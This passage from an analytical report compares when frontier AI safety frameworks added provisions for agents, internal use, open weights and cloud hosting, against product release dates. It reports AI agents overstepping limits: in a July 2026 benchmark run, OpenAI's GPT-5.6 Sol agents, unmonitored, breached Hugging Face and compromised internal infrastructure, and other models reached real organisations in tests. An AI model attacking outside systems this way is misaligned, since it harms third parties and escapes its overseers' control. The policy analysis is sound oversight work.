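A looser count, which requires only a capability threshold for autonomous action, reverses all of these results. By that count, Anthropic's framework came 399 days before computer use, OpenAI's came 402 days before Operator, and Google's came 208 days before Project Mariner. Whether the frameworks lagged or led on agents therefore depends on which count is used.

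### Internal use, weights and third-party channels

For the remaining modes, some dates are impossible to know, because no company announces the day its staff start using a model and outsiders can't tell when a model first ran code during training. Public statements sometimes give a latest possible date, which the table uses to set a minimum lag. "At most" marks a provision that was in force by the date given.

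| Mode | Developer | First product or use | First provision | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Anthropic | Unknown | 19 September 2023 | Unknown |
| Internal use | Google | By 29 October 2024 | 22 September 2025 | At least 328 |
| Internal use | OpenAI | By 14 March 2023 | 15 April 2025 | At least 763 |
| Training and testing | OpenAI | Unknown | 15 April 2025, for forecast severe risks only | Unknown |
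| Open weights | Meta | February 2023 (Llama) | February 2025 | About 710 |
| Open weights | Google | 21 February 2024 (Gemma) | By 17 April 2026 | At most 786 |
| Open weights | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 (gpt-oss) | 15 April 2025 | −112 |
| Open weights | Anthropic | None | 19 September 2023 | No product |
| Fine-tuning service | OpenAI | By 22 August 2023 | 15 April 2025 | At least 602 |
| Cloud hosting | Anthropic | 13 April 2023 (Bedrock preview) | 19 September 2023 | 159 |
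| Cloud hosting | OpenAI | By January 2023 (Microsoft Azure) | 28 May 2026, indirectly | More than 1,200 |

OpenAI's figure for internal use is based on its GPT-4 launch announcement of 14 March 2023, which said staff were already using the model for programming and other work. Google's is based on chief executive Sundar Pichai's statement to investors on 29 October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. Both uses were less risky than an agent running with few restrictions on a research cluster. The companies haven't published the more important date, when staff first gave an agent wide permissions.

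The minimum lag for Google also depends on excluding its first framework, from May 2024. That framework listed monitoring of large internal deployments as a possible measure but didn't specify which models needed it, so it doesn't meet the counting rule. Counting it would shorten the lag, perhaps to zero.

Third-party channels have the longest delay in the table. OpenAI's models were on sale through Microsoft's cloud for more than three years before OpenAI promised, in its document on legal duties, to consider a model's distribution strategy when choosing safety measures.

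OpenAI's rule on released weights is the only one that clearly came before the product it covers. OpenAI published it 112 days before releasing gpt-oss. It had released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but that model was far too weak to raise the risks that frameworks deal with. OpenAI had already announced its plan for an open model when it published the rule, so the lead is smaller than 112 days suggests.

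Lag also doesn't measure whether a provision lasts. Anthropic's lag on cloud hosting is still 159 days, even though the company removed its rules on partners 889 days after its first policy took effect. Similarly, OpenAI's lag on its replication threshold didn't change when it dropped the threshold in version 2.

### Testing the claim that the frameworks lagged

The criticism that safety frameworks trailed the products needs more than dates. It has three premises:

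1. The old text left out the mode.
2. The mode carried a risk that the capability thresholds didn't catch.
3. The product came before the rule.

The middle one matters most, because if a mode added no risk beyond what the thresholds already covered, the delay in writing a rule for it affected only the paperwork.

All three early frameworks mentioned autonomy, so someone had thought about agents, but that doesn't show that anyone had written adequate safeguards for them.

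For staff use, weights and partners, the premise largely holds for OpenAI's beta but not for Anthropic's first policy.

A subtler objection is that a framework needn't name a mode, because a committee can extend coverage case by case. OpenAI (2023) set up its Safety Advisory Group in the beta version of its framework, which it described as a "living document". The company later tested Operator and deep research before any text required it. Such discretion has an advantage over rules, since nobody can list every future product.

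Discretion helps only when somebody brings the case to the committee. A product launch gives staff a reason to do that, because it has a date, a marketing plan and a system card to write, while a benchmark run has none of these. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was running unmonitored because staff had underestimated it, and people who underestimate a model don't ask a committee whether it needs special treatment. Discretion can also reduce coverage, as OpenAI's reading of the internal-use clause did for GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders also can't hold a company to a decision it hasn't yet made.

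Independent comparisons of the frameworks are of limited help. METR recorded which elements appear in each policy but did not grade them. One element, conditions for halting development, bears directly on models in training. OpenAI's condition was among the firmest on paper, but it depended on a Critical rating, so it did not cover the benchmark runs of July 2026. A count of elements a few months before that incident would still have given OpenAI full credit. The same comparison found measures to protect weights in 11 policies, which is a good sign for preventing theft but doesn't show whether the policies address hosting by partners or deliberate release.

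The objection to the claim that the thresholds missed a risk is that they apply however a model is used. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen can do so through a chat window, an agent or a cloud marketplace, and the developer only has to find this out once. On this view, a framework organised around capability is meant to apply regardless of the product, and listing the ways a model can be used only clutters it.

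This is mostly right for biology. ChatGPT agent's tools mattered, but the ordinary test for biological risk included them. The agent reached High through that test, and the safeguards followed.

There is also little sign that the 82-day gap did any harm. During the gap, OpenAI released Operator and deep research, and from March 2025 it sold a version of Operator to developers. OpenAI rated Operator's autonomy Low, and the agent's risks fell well below the level of harm that the framework was written to prevent. If the framework had included a rule on agents in January, OpenAI would probably have run the same tests.

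The objection does not hold for training and testing. GPT-5.6 Sol was already rated High for cybersecurity when it took part in the Hugging Face breach, but the deployment safeguards that came with the rating did not cover benchmark runs. According to OpenAI, the agents also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure.

This breach, too, was far from a catastrophe, so a framework about thousands of deaths arguably did not fail by allowing it. But the incident involved a model rated one level below Critical, and version 2 would have required no more of OpenAI if the same agents had attacked a hospital network. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that models reached real organisations during tests.

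Internal use is an intermediate case. Google and Anthropic have both said that a model can be dangerous inside the company before any release, which amounts to admitting that a framework tied to release would miss some risks. But apart from the incidents in testing, nobody has shown that an internal deployment caused serious harm during the years when the frameworks barely covered it. The evidence that they missed a risk is therefore a good argument about what could happen.

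Rules have not always come after products. OpenAI's rules mentioned the release of weights before gpt-oss came out, and Anthropic, which has never offered an open-weight model, wrote a condition for releasing one years ago. Companies seem able to write rules early when they have doubts about making a product, or when they know that its release can't be undone. Neither applied to agents, which the companies were keen to sell and could switch off.

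For agents, the rules also lagged behind the products less consistently than a single figure implies. OpenAI's rule came after Operator but before ChatGPT agent and the cloud version of Codex, which brought its agents to many more people. Internal use almost certainly came before the rules covering it at OpenAI and Google, even without exact dates. Training must have come first at every company, since nobody could have written a framework for frontier models without first training some.

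### What OpenAI conceded in August 2026

When OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, it conceded that its approach had to extend beyond the existing one. This is the best evidence that a framework had fallen behind, because companies don't like to admit such things, and an admission deserves more weight than a company's praise of its own policies.

OpenAI's announcement concerned monitoring, alignment and security during training. OpenAI gave rising capability as the reason, pointing to what it was seeing from upcoming models. Nothing in the announcement concerns weights, fine-tuning or cloud partners, and nothing in it suggests that the 2025 rule on agents had come too late. eWeek wrote that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated and had called the original framework "obsolete", but the announcement contains neither statement. The rules in force were those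 of April 2025, not the original ones of December 2023.

A reading more favourable to OpenAI is that the framework worked as intended. An if-then commitment is supposed to set a rule before any model triggers it, and the Critical threshold was in place 479 days before Astra, the first model to trigger it. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, it slowed down and spent heavily on containment. Axios described the slowdown as something the framework required.

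The rule was incomplete because version 2 had left the Critical standard for a later update. By 5 December, 95 days after OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, the company had apparently still not published that update. This is a different kind of lag, because it is measured against a date the company chose and does not depend on what counts as an agent or a product.

Outside OpenAI, the clearest support comes from the UK government. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk" and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute tests models in partnership with developers, so it has seen more than most critics, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It criticises practices as well as documents, which is harsher than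 criticising documents alone. It wants to work with companies on practices that could later become formal technical standards, and doesn't propose to impose requirements.

OpenAI's practices have changed more since July than in the previous year. Within four months of the Hugging Face incident, the company had issued guidelines on safety cases and set out safeguards for each stage from research to release. In May it had described its Preparedness Framework as meant to reflect its "evolving practices", but it has not revised the framework in the 599 days since April 2025.
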